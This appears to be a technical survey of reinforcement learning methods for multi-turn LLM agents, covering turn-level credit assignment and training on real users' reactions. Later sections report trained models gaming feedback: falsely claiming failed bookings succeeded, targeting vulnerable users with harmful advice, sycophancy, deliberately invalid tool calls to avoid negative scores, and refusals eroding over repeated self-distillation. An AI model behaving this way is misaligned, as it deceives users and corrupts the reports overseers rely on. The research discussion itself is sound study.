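REFUEL generates new conversations in every round. This reduces distribution shift and keeps the comparisons from going out of date, which may have happened in Education Dialogue.

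In the experiments, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user and GPT-4 judged the results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REFUEL beat Llama-3.1-70B on long dialogues, and it outperformed the comparison methods mainly in later turns. Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose behaviour the training data cover.

### Preference losses without a reward model

With a fixed set of preferred and rejected episodes and no simulator, a developer can extend DPO from replies to trajectories. The loss for one pair is

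$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\tau^+}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\;-\;\beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\tau^-}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)$$

where $\tau^+$ is the preferred episode and $\tau^-$ the rejected one. The sums cover only the model's own messages and tool calls, because the true probabilities of the users' replies cancel, as they do in the KL penalty.

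A language model can also assign a probability to the user's words, but that probability is the model's own prediction and changes during training. If the loss included the user's messages or the tool's output, the model could lower the loss by predicting that text better in preferred episodes, without acting any better. If an episode contained 200 tokens of the agent's text and 2,000 tokens of search results, most of the training signal could go into predicting the search results.

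Extending the sum to many turns complicates DPO's derivation, which contains a normalising term that depends on the situation. The term cancels between two replies to the same request, but two conversations pass through different situations after the first turn, so their later terms may not cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) obtain a loss without these terms in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. Their method, DMPO, penalises drift in the combinations of situations and actions that the policy visits, instead of drift in its choices in each situation separately.

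DMPO also adjusts for length so that episodes don't count more simply because they are longer. If training raises the log-probability of every turn in a preferred episode by the same amount, the plain sum rises three times as much for a twelve-turn episode as for a four-turn one.

These losses take little compute, but they learn only from the episodes in the data. They also lower the probability of every turn in a rejected episode, including the good ones. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* (2025) compares several methods on a grid puzzle and a shared-control racing task. DPO and a related method risked making the policy worse when the data lacked rejected examples that were actually bad. Human comparisons of long episodes will contain many pairs in which the rejected episode was nearly as good as the preferred one.

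### Turn rewards from whole-episode comparisons

Episode comparisons can also train a separate model to reward individual turns. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a method called iStar that does this while the policy trains. At each update, the policy produces eight episodes per task, an outcome score sorts them into good and bad, and a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, trains on pairs of them with the trajectory loss above. The reference in that loss is the latest earlier version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward for a turn is then

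$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

A turn gets a positive reward if the second model assigns it a higher probability than the old policy did, so nobody has to label individual turns. The second model tends to assign a higher probability when similar turns appear more often in good episodes than in bad ones.

Liu and colleagues normalise these rewards over all turns in the group and add the result to the episode's advantage:

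$$A = A_{\text{episode}} + \alpha A_{\text{turn}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$. In the group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, a good question in the failed episode might have a turn advantage of +1.2. Its total is −0.53 instead of −1.73, so training still discourages it, but much less. A careless turn with −1.0 gets −2.73.

On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 77.4% of the time with episode credit alone and 86.5% with iStar, averaged over three runs. (The episode-only version used RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others.) On a visual version of Sokoban, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. A smaller test, with one run per version, shows how much the details matter:

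| Credit on WebShop | Success |
|---|---|
| Episode score only | 76.6% |
| Turn rewards added into the episode score | 81.3% |
| A learned reward for every token | 82.0% |
| A learned reward for every turn, kept separate | 89.1% |

Summing the turn rewards before calculating advantages again gives every turn the same credit. Rewarding single tokens divides credit too finely, and Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result of token rewards to noise.

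WebShop's score is computed, so the test closest to human judgement was SOTOPIA, a set of social role plays in which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how far the agent achieved its goal. With a Llama model in the hard scenarios, iStar raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%. Ordinary GRPO beat multi-turn DPO on SOTOPIA by a wide margin, whether DPO used fixed or fresh data.

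The theory behind iStar guarantees that the turn rewards add up to a total that explains the comparisons, but not that each turn receives its correct share when data are limited. If a user is easy to please, nearly any continuation will end well, and the second model may credit whatever the agent wrote next. The outcome judge's mistakes also carry over into the turn rewards. For example, if the judge ranked flattering conversations higher, the second model would reward flattering turns.

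### A critic that knows the hidden answer

SWEET-RL (2025) gives the critic information that the policy does not receive, such as the simulated user's goal or a reference solution. This lets the critic judge whether a question brings the agent closer to what the user wants. The policy runs without the critic after training. In tests where agents worked with simulated users on code and web pages, SWEET-RL improved success and win rates by about six percentage points over other multi-turn methods.

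In the Newport example, a critic with access to the hidden answer can favour guessing for most users even though asking is better on average. Suppose the agent's guess matches the right town for 60% of users. The critic assigns an immediate answer a value of 1 for those users and 0 for the rest, and assigns asking a value of 0.95 for everyone. On average, asking is better by 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.35. But SWEET-RL turns the critic's ranking of candidate replies into preference pairs, and 60% of the pairs here would favour guessing. The ranking leaves out the size of each difference, although guessing is better by only 0.05 when it is right and worse by 0.95 when it is wrong. A developer can keep these sizes, or average the critic's values over several hidden goals that fit the same request.

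### Training on conversations as if they were single replies

All the methods that produce fresh episodes during training need someone or something to answer the policy. *Iterative Policy Optimization*, from a team at Meta, replaces this with a cycle of deployment and retraining. Its first version appeared in November 2025, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
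2. Give every message in the log the reward that followed it, and train a reward model to predict that number from the transcript so far and the message. The result is an estimate of the Q-function $Q^\pi$.
3. Take situations from the log, sample several candidate replies to each, score them with the estimate of $Q^\pi$, and update the policy with ordinary single-reply GRPO.
4. Deploy the new policy and repeat.

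The label in the second step is the discounted return

$$G_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

If $\gamma = 0.95$ and a support conversation with six agent messages ends with the problem solved, the last message gets a label of 1 and the first gets $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. If the problem is not solved, all six get 0. A single label is therefore as crude a measure of a message's quality as equal credit. The reward model separates good messages from bad ones by averaging over many conversations in which similar messages appear in similar situations.

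Steps 2 and 3 need no user, because the estimate of $Q^\pi$ already includes how users tend to respond. *CollabLLM* estimated nearly the same quantity by simulating three continuations for each reply. Meta's method needs continuations only once, to fit the reward model, and gets them from real users.

#### Why improving one reply at a time is enough

Suppose the new policy $\pi'$ satisfies, in every situation $s$,

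$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Then $\pi'$ has at least as high a value over the whole conversation from any starting point. This seems surprising, because $Q^\pi$ is defined with the old policy writing all later turns, but the new policy will actually write them.

The argument replaces the old policy one turn at a time. Let $\pi'$ write only the first message, with $\pi$ continuing. By assumption, the expected result is at least as good as before. Now let $\pi'$ write the second message too. Whatever situation the conversation has reached, the assumption applies there as well, so the result again cannot get worse. Repeating this for each later turn ends with $\pi'$ writing everything. The total gain is

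$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $A^\pi$ is the advantage under the old policy. In the Newport example, a new policy that asks 60% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average first-turn value of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81, up from 0.67.

#### Where the approximation breaks

The expectation in the last formula is over situations the new policy reaches, but GRPO improves the average score over situations in the old policy's log. The new policy can do better on that average but worse in a few rare situations, and then reach those situations more often once deployed.

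The estimate of $Q^\pi$ also has errors. If it can be off by up to $\epsilon$ for any reply, a turn that appears to be an improvement may have a true advantage as low as $-2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and ten turns, the proof allows a total loss of up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if GRPO works perfectly. The real loss will usually be much smaller, but GRPO searches for replies with high predicted values, and some of those values are high only because of estimation error.

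Detecting small differences between replies takes many conversations. A developer would need about 6,000 conversations with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that leads to success 82% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. The estimate is more useful for larger differences, such as whether to ask a question before answering.

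If the deployed policy nearly always writes the same reply, the log contains little evidence about alternatives. The Meta team suggests using the prompt to randomly vary the tone, length and use of emoji. But the conversations then come from a different policy than $\pi$, so plain averaging no longer estimates $Q^\pi$. Estimating it requires reweighting the data or using a method closer to ArCHer's. The team also chose not to estimate the best possible policy's values from one log, since that would take repeated improvement steps towards replies the log doesn't cover. Deploying the updated policy after each step keeps the data close to the policy.

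The first version of the paper contained only theory and mentioned a trial in progress on live shopping conversations. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the ICLR 2026 version, adds tests in simulated conversations inspired by sales. The latest version has six negotiation environments. The method did best in five but was beaten in CaSiNo, where two campers divide supplies. The other negotiator was always a fixed language model that answered every message and did not change its behavior between rounds, which makes the task easier than real deployment.

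### When equal credit does well

In *UserRL* (2025), Qian, Liu and colleagues found little benefit in distinguishing between turns. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in five environments with simulated users, then tested them in those five and three more. The environments reward individual turns for progress, for example when the agent discovers a traveller's preference. This let the team independently vary how they combined the turn rewards into one score for the episode and how they divided credit among the turns.

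An episode's score was either the sum of its turn rewards or a discounted sum, $\sum_j \gamma^{j-1} r_j$, which favours early progress. Within the episode, either all turns received equal credit, or each turn received a rescaled version of its own reward or the discounted total of the rewards that followed.

| Score for the episode | Credit for turns | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
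| Discounted sum | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted sum | Rescaled turn reward | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Discounted sum | Rewards that followed | 0.490 | 0.554 |

Changing the episode score raised the average by about 0.06 for both models. Both ways of giving turns different amounts of credit did worse than giving them equal credit. Training collapsed when it used the raw turn rewards, because most turns receive no reward, even when later success depends on them, as it does on a question that narrows down the answer.

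Discounting probably helped in part because it ranks attempts even when all of them succeed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that finishes on its second turn scores 0.90 and one that finishes on its sixth scores 0.59. Under the plain sum both score 1, so a group of such attempts gives GRPO no learning signal. But discounting can also discourage useful questions. In the Newport example, asking delays the answer by a turn, so it is still the better choice only if 0.95$\gamma$ exceeds 0.60, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.63.

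These results are less general than they look, because travel planning made up 47% of the test cases and accounted for about half of the gain from discounting. Qian and colleagues also give only one figure per setting and don't report how much it varies across training runs. The advantage formula they print can't be complete. It compares a turn's reward with the group's average episode score, so under equal credit every attempt in a group would get the same advantage, and the policy couldn't learn which attempt was better. If the two versions with unequal credit did use that formula, they compared numbers on different scales, which could partly explain their poor results.

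The conflict with iStar is also smaller than it first appears. Qian and colleagues tested fixed rules, which they note cannot distinguish an insightful question from an irrelevant one if both earn zero. iStar learns the difference from the outcomes of many episodes. Together, the experiments suggest that a poor turn reward is worse than none, and that a learned one can add several points when the outcome score is reliable.

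Published comparisons of the learned methods depend on how well each team tunes its baselines. Xue and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with plans succeeded on 84.2% of WebShop tasks. Liu and colleagues report 84.1% for a competing method, GiGPO, at the same size. GiGPO assigns credit to turns by comparing different actions taken in identical situations. This suits a shop, where pages recur, but not a conversation, where the same transcript almost never occurs twice.

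For conversations of a few turns with a simulator that needs little compute, giving each turn equal credit and sampling many attempts is the sensible first choice. Learned turn values become more attractive as episodes grow longer or attempts need more compute, if similar decisions recur often enough for a model to learn their effects. Meta's cycle suits a product with many logged outcomes and no credible simulator. A trajectory preference loss suits a project with only a fixed set of labelled pairs, though it should be the first method to question if performance falls.

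### How instability shows

The average reward can stay high while the updates get worse. With a success rate of 95% and eight attempts per task, about two thirds of GRPO groups contain only successes and produce no update. Most of the rest contain one failure, and every turn in that failed attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy then learns mainly from rare failures, many of which may be judging errors. A developer should track the share of groups with identical scores and read the remaining failures. Harder tasks help if those failures turn out to be judging errors.

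Large swings in validation scores are another sign. On WebShop, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained with token-level rewards improved quickly at first, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. With longer training, both GiGPO and plain episode credit became less stable and sometimes performed worse. In ArCHer, learning became unstable when the store held only the latest 48 episodes, probably because the models overfitted to them. A larger store fixed the problem.

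Developers should plot any learned turn reward beside the outcome score. In iStar's successful runs, turn rewards rose first and outcome scores followed. If turn rewards keep rising while outcomes stay flat, the policy is probably exploiting the turn reward. A Q-function allows a more exact check. If it predicts an average success rate of 0.80 for the new policy's replies and the next deployment reaches 0.70, the estimate was 0.10 too high, and the next update should be smaller or use more varied data. Comparing predictions with results at each turn number shows where in the conversation the error begins.

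A weak starting point can look like a credit assignment problem. When Qian and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the raw models, progress stopped early. Models first trained on example conversations from GPT-4o started higher and kept improving. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* also reports that adding an imitation term to GRPO made it more robust in some multi-turn tasks.

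Liu and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both removed the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Removing it is easier to justify when a program decides success, as in WebShop, than when the reward comes from a model of human judgement, because the penalty helps limit the effect of that model's errors.

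## Using real users' reactions as reward

Meta's cycle of deployment and retraining requires a logged outcome for each conversation, but many conversations have none. Users do react during conversations, by rating a reply, correcting it, saying thanks or leaving, and developers can train on these reactions without paying raters or building a simulator.

### What a reaction may mean

Suppose an assistant answers the Newport request with times for the wrong town. One user writes "no, the one in Wales". Another resends the request with "Wales" added. A third closes the window and looks elsewhere, which leaves the same record as a user who got the right timetable and needed nothing more.

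| Reaction | What it may mean | What else it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or high rating | The reply solved the problem | The reply was flattering, or wrong but convincing |
| Correction | The reply contained an error | The user is mistaken, or is adding a personal preference |
| Rephrased request | The reply missed the point | A good reply showed the user what to ask |
| Thanks | The user is satisfied | The user is being polite |
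| Edit to the model's text | The text had faults | The draft was good enough to be worth polishing |
| Silence or leaving | The user has finished | The user has given up |

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with some feedback on the last reply and 4.8% repeated a request without feedback.

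Praise is also risky to reward. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where visitors test and compare models. (This is not the Liu behind iStar.) In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On LMSYS, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

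Even counting feedback is difficult. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages from users. By the GPT-4o count, feedback and repeated requests made up only about 45% of all messages after the first. The hand-labelled sample was small and had many long conversations, and Liu and colleagues counted requests for missing information as negative feedback, though another reader might call them new questions. An automatic detector built on GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations.

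The users who react are not a random sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, 2% of them click thumbs-up, and 10% of the other 200 click thumbs-down. The developer receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so 44% are positive. If a warmer closing line doubles the share of satisfied users who click, the figure rises to 62%, although nobody is more satisfied. To correct for this, a developer has to estimate who responds, for example by asking a random sample of users and following up with those who don't answer.

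### Rewarding longer conversations

An early live experiment used whether users kept talking as its main signal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and they trained a small reward model to predict this label. The chatbot used the reward model for rejection sampling, as WebGPT did, sending the highest-scoring of four candidate replies at every turn.

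Irvine and colleagues also tried predicting whether the user would press the button for a different reply. In a 30-day test with new users, they compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
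| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. (The margins on the last column are about 4.5 points.) *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot: people who had very long sessions had fewer sessions. That finding is only a correlation, but both results make conversation length a doubtful target even for a company that cares only about engagement. Length is an even worse target for an assistant with a task to do, because every misunderstanding adds messages.

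Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Explicit ratings did little better. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points). A model that predicted ratings of three stars or more increased conversation length by 9.8%, so most of the useful information was in the few low ratings.

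### Scoring the next message by keywords

A developer can also turn the user's next message directly into a number. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, do this without calling another model. Their reward has roughly the form

$$\hat r_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_t\, k(u_{t+1}),\,-1,\,1\big)$$

where $k$ adds up keywords in the next message $u_{t+1}$. Negative words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count −1, and positive ones such as "thanks" or "continue" count up to +1. The factor $d_t$ is 1 if the message is on the same topic as the previous one. If the cosine similarity of the two messages' embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) is below 0.2, $d_t$ is smaller, because a user who changes the subject reveals little about the last reply.

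The reward does not train the language model. It adjusts a numerical profile of each user, which helps the system choose which remembered preferences to put in the prompt, such as "include type hints in code". A bad reply may have nothing to do with that choice, so a gate $g_t$ scales the update:

$$A_t = g_t\,(\hat r_t - b)$$

where $b$ is the user's running average reward. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and the user writes "this is incorrect, redo it", which scores −1 after clipping. If the system had found no relevant preference, the choice of preferences was probably at fault, so $g_t$ is 0.9 and the update is −1.08. If it had found a relevant one, the language model probably caused the error, so $g_t$ is 0.2 and the update is −0.24. When Hao and colleagues removed the gate, the profiles grew out of control and drifted in the wrong direction.

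Keywords are a crude measure. A student who asks "why is my proof incorrect?" is not complaining about the last reply, and "continue" may mean that the reply broke off in the middle. A repeated request with no listed word scores 0, although repetition is one of the clearer signs of failure. Keywords also can't measure the reaction of a user who leaves, because there is no message to score.

Hao and colleagues tested the whole system on mathematics and coding tasks with simulated users. It solved about as many tasks as a strong baseline that wrote notes on past sessions, but with fewer timeouts and less effort from the user. Real users' messages would be a harder test of the keyword rule. If a developer used this reward to train the policy itself, the policy could raise its score by learning to get users to say "thanks".

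### Turning a correction into a preference

Corrections contain more information than a score, because they often state what was wrong. Jin and colleagues use that content in reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which they developed at Meta. The first version, user-guided rewrites, works as follows:

1. Find a user message that gives feedback on the previous reply, such as a request for more details.
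2. Have the model revise that reply to take the feedback into account.
3. Treat the revision as preferred and the original as rejected.
4. Discard the pair if a reward model scores the revision below the original, or if a second filter finds the data poor.
5. Train on the remaining pairs with DPO.

The training also uses each user's past conversations, which a language model summarises as a persona. The persona might include a preference for concrete evidence, for example. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the persona added to the prompt. If one user asks for statistics, the policy can learn to supply them to users with similar personas instead of to everyone.

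The second version, user-based rewards, covers requests that received no feedback. The model samples 64 replies, and a reward model scores each one based on the conversation and the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the preference pair. The user never saw these replies, so the scores are estimates of what someone with that history would like.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat. They tested it on later conversations from 100 users, using OpenAI's o3 to judge its replies against ChatGPT's original ones. The table gives win rates for test prompts without a persona.

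| Training | Fits the user's preferences | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Replies rewritten without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Replies rewritten with the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward model with personas | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on what users had said. Rewriting replies without the feedback raised the overall win rate by 13.8 points, and including the feedback added another 5.7. Personas added 8.3 points on fit with the user's preferences but only 3.4 overall. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test without user histories, the results were nearly the same, at 77.9% for training with personas and 77.0% without them.

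In one study, ten people each judged 50 turns. They preferred the two versions of RLHI to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The study does not show that users' reactions caused the improvement, because it did not include the versions trained without feedback or personas, and the participants judged other people's conversations.

The users' messages in the training data also might not match the replies before them. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new assistant replies, so a complaint about missing statistics could follow a reply full of them. This mismatch would not arise if a developer trained the same model that users had talked to.

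User-guided rewrites improved the overall win rate by 23.4 points with the filters, but by only 2.5 without them. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to harmful, inconsistent or low-quality feedback in the logs. But filtering also puts the reward model's output ahead of the user's feedback, so it may discard useful corrections that the model misjudges.

RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. For those runs, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in a mathematical solution without saying how to fix it. All of this training compares single replies. A correction shows the immediate effect of one turn, but RLHI does not use it to judge the whole conversation.

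### Whether the corrections help

Liu and colleagues had found less benefit from corrections a few months earlier. They had GPT-4o-mini write better replies to requests that had received negative feedback, showing it either the request alone or the feedback as well. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new replies. Models trained on the replies written with feedback scored higher than those trained on the replies written without it in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions. They scored lower in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more precise requests. In the worst case, a Mistral model's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

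One likely reason is that many corrections apply only to the person who made them. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe will give one to people who never asked for it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify real corrections, and it labeled only 47.9% as applicable to everyone with the same request. RLHI's personas are one way to use the remaining corrections.

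Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the fault lies mainly in the evaluation. They had a language model insert an error into good answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, it deleted the condition from a database command so that the command would erase every account. Another model then revised each answer, with or without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and helped the much smaller Qwen3-8B more. Feedback that said only that something was wrong still helped a little.

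A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen3-8B. On real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. An AI judge that cannot find an error on its own may well miss the correction and choose the answer with the better style. A reward model that filters users' corrections could fail the same way.

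The results on real conversations are less certain. A language model judged which revisions had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators was only κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. The argument also explains only part of the earlier result. When the reward model that Liu and colleagues used was not given the feedback, it scored the feedback-based reply higher in 19% of LMSYS cases. With the feedback, that rose to 48%, still no better than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected answers, so it is still unknown whether better evaluation would reveal a benefit from training.

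### Learning to win approval

The main objection to training on users' reactions is that a policy can earn approval without helping. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and other language models as simulated users that gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the best and worst conversations were used to train the policy with KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of pairs.

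In the four kinds of conversation, users talked about personal problems, asked whether to try something harmful, asked political questions, or wanted help with a booking. In the booking task, the tool failed, but the user could not see that. Users tended to give negative feedback when the policy mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

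In a further experiment, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful advice. The policy learned to give that advice to them and behaved properly with everyone else. If a share $q$ of users rewards harmful advice, the average reward is

$$(1-q)\,R_{\text{others}} + q\,R_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

When the conversation shows which group a user belongs to, the policy can maximise each group's reward term separately. A small $q$ gives it fewer examples to learn from but doesn't change which policy earns the highest reward. Targeting also appeared when the users' descriptions did not say that they were gullible. A persona like those in RLHI would make it easier to tell users apart, so personalised training needs to be tested specifically on vulnerable users.

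Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. In the booking task, this filter stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

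Williams and colleagues simulated these users, and they acknowledge that the simulation in one task was unrealistic by design. Conversations in the main experiments had at most two turns, and trial runs with up to ten turns were too unstable to increase the harm. The experiments show that the incentive can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it would do so with real users.

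A stronger safeguard for the booking task would be an automatic check that the agent's final message matches the database. If the developer multiplied the user's rating by 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, a false claim would receive no reward, while an honest report of failure could still receive some. The check would not stop the agent from discouraging a booking, so it would also have to verify that the agent told the user about the error. No such check exists for advice on personal problems.

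OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It did not measure the separate effect of the thumbs data.

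OpenAI's safeguards had not stopped the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It then promised to add such tests and said that behavioural problems could block future releases. A live comparison is a poor safeguard here because it measures the same user approval that the policy has learned to win.

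### Repeated updates from live use

Some products train on reactions continuously. Cursor, a code editor, described such a system for its autocomplete model in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025). In its example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. A suggestion with probability $p$ of being accepted has an expected reward of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 25%, so the policy learns not to make suggestions below that threshold. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But programmers often accept code before they know whether it works, so developers should also track how much of it remains after later edits and testing.

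Repeated updates can also cause harm that no reward favours. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a method that trains a model to choose words as if it could see some extra text, even when that text is absent. If the extra text is a user's reaction, this training builds the reaction's influence into the model. The updated model then serves as the teacher for the next update.

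The team trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user, either enthusiastic or practical, gave friendly feedback and was instructed to accept refusals. After repeated updates, the model complied with up to 64% of the harmful requests in a separate test, compared with 31% before training. When the feedback was always the single word "Excellent", compliance reached 97%. The feedback "Do not help with my request" did not cause this rise.

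Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that friendly text slightly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few words, which matter most for refusals, and that each round amplifies the change. The effect was larger in bigger models, up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Ordinary harmless requests did not produce it, but harmless requests chosen by a special search did. Mixing ordinary requests with the harmful ones gave no protection. The reported figures come from the checkpoints that scored worst on safety in a validation test, excluding those that wrote nonsense. No real users took part, and the method differs from RLHI and from reward-based training, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

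Gradual drift of this kind is easy to miss if a developer compares each update only with the one before. If compliance with harmful requests rises by one percentage point per update, no single change looks alarming, but after 30 updates it has risen by 30 points. The developer should therefore run the same refusal and sycophancy tests on each new version as on the original model. The developer should also keep a small group of users on the original model and have independent raters compare conversations from the two groups. If thumbs-up ratings rise but the raters see no improvement, the policy is probably learning to win approval.

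## Rewarding outcomes that arrive after the episode

Raters can judge which of two conversations looks better, but they usually can't tell whether the advice worked. For example, a tenant who asks an assistant for help getting a deposit back finds out weeks later whether the landlord paid, and may never tell the assistant.

A reward is delayed if the result becomes known only after the episode, perhaps days or months later, if at all. A reward is sparse if it arrives only at the end of the episode, which is how *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses the term. Writers often confuse the two. For example, Liu (2025), in *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning*, calls a purchase at the end of a sales conversation delayed, although it is sparse by these definitions.

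Many tasks have both kinds of result:

| Task | Known at the end of the episode | Known later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | The customer buys | The customer keeps the product or returns it |
| Coding | The tests pass | The code is still in use next month |
| Tutoring | The student answers correctly | The student remembers the lesson |
| Advice | The user says it sounds sensible | The advice works |

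When a reward is delayed, the developer doesn't yet have a score to divide among the turns, as they would with a sparse reward. Getting the outcomes into the log is harder than the next step, which is to fit a Q-function to them, as in Meta's cycle.

### Why late results are hard to use

Many outcomes never reach the developer, and leaving those episodes out of training can teach the policy to avoid being scored. Cursor had this problem when it trained its coding agent, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions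 instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. Dropping every user who fails to report back creates a similar incentive, because a policy will look better if its failures drive people away than if they lead to complaints.

Outcomes also have causes outside the conversation. The tenant may get the deposit back because the landlord was honest, and a student may remember a lesson because a teacher repeated it. If the developer assigns users to two policies at random, these causes affect both groups equally on average, but they still add noise.

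The policy may have changed by the time the result arrives. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that pace, a product with a 30-day returns window would go through 144 versions before the window closed. A developer can reweight old episodes by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce them, but the weights quickly become extreme. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to write each of ten messages, the episode gets a weight of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and a few such episodes dominate the update.

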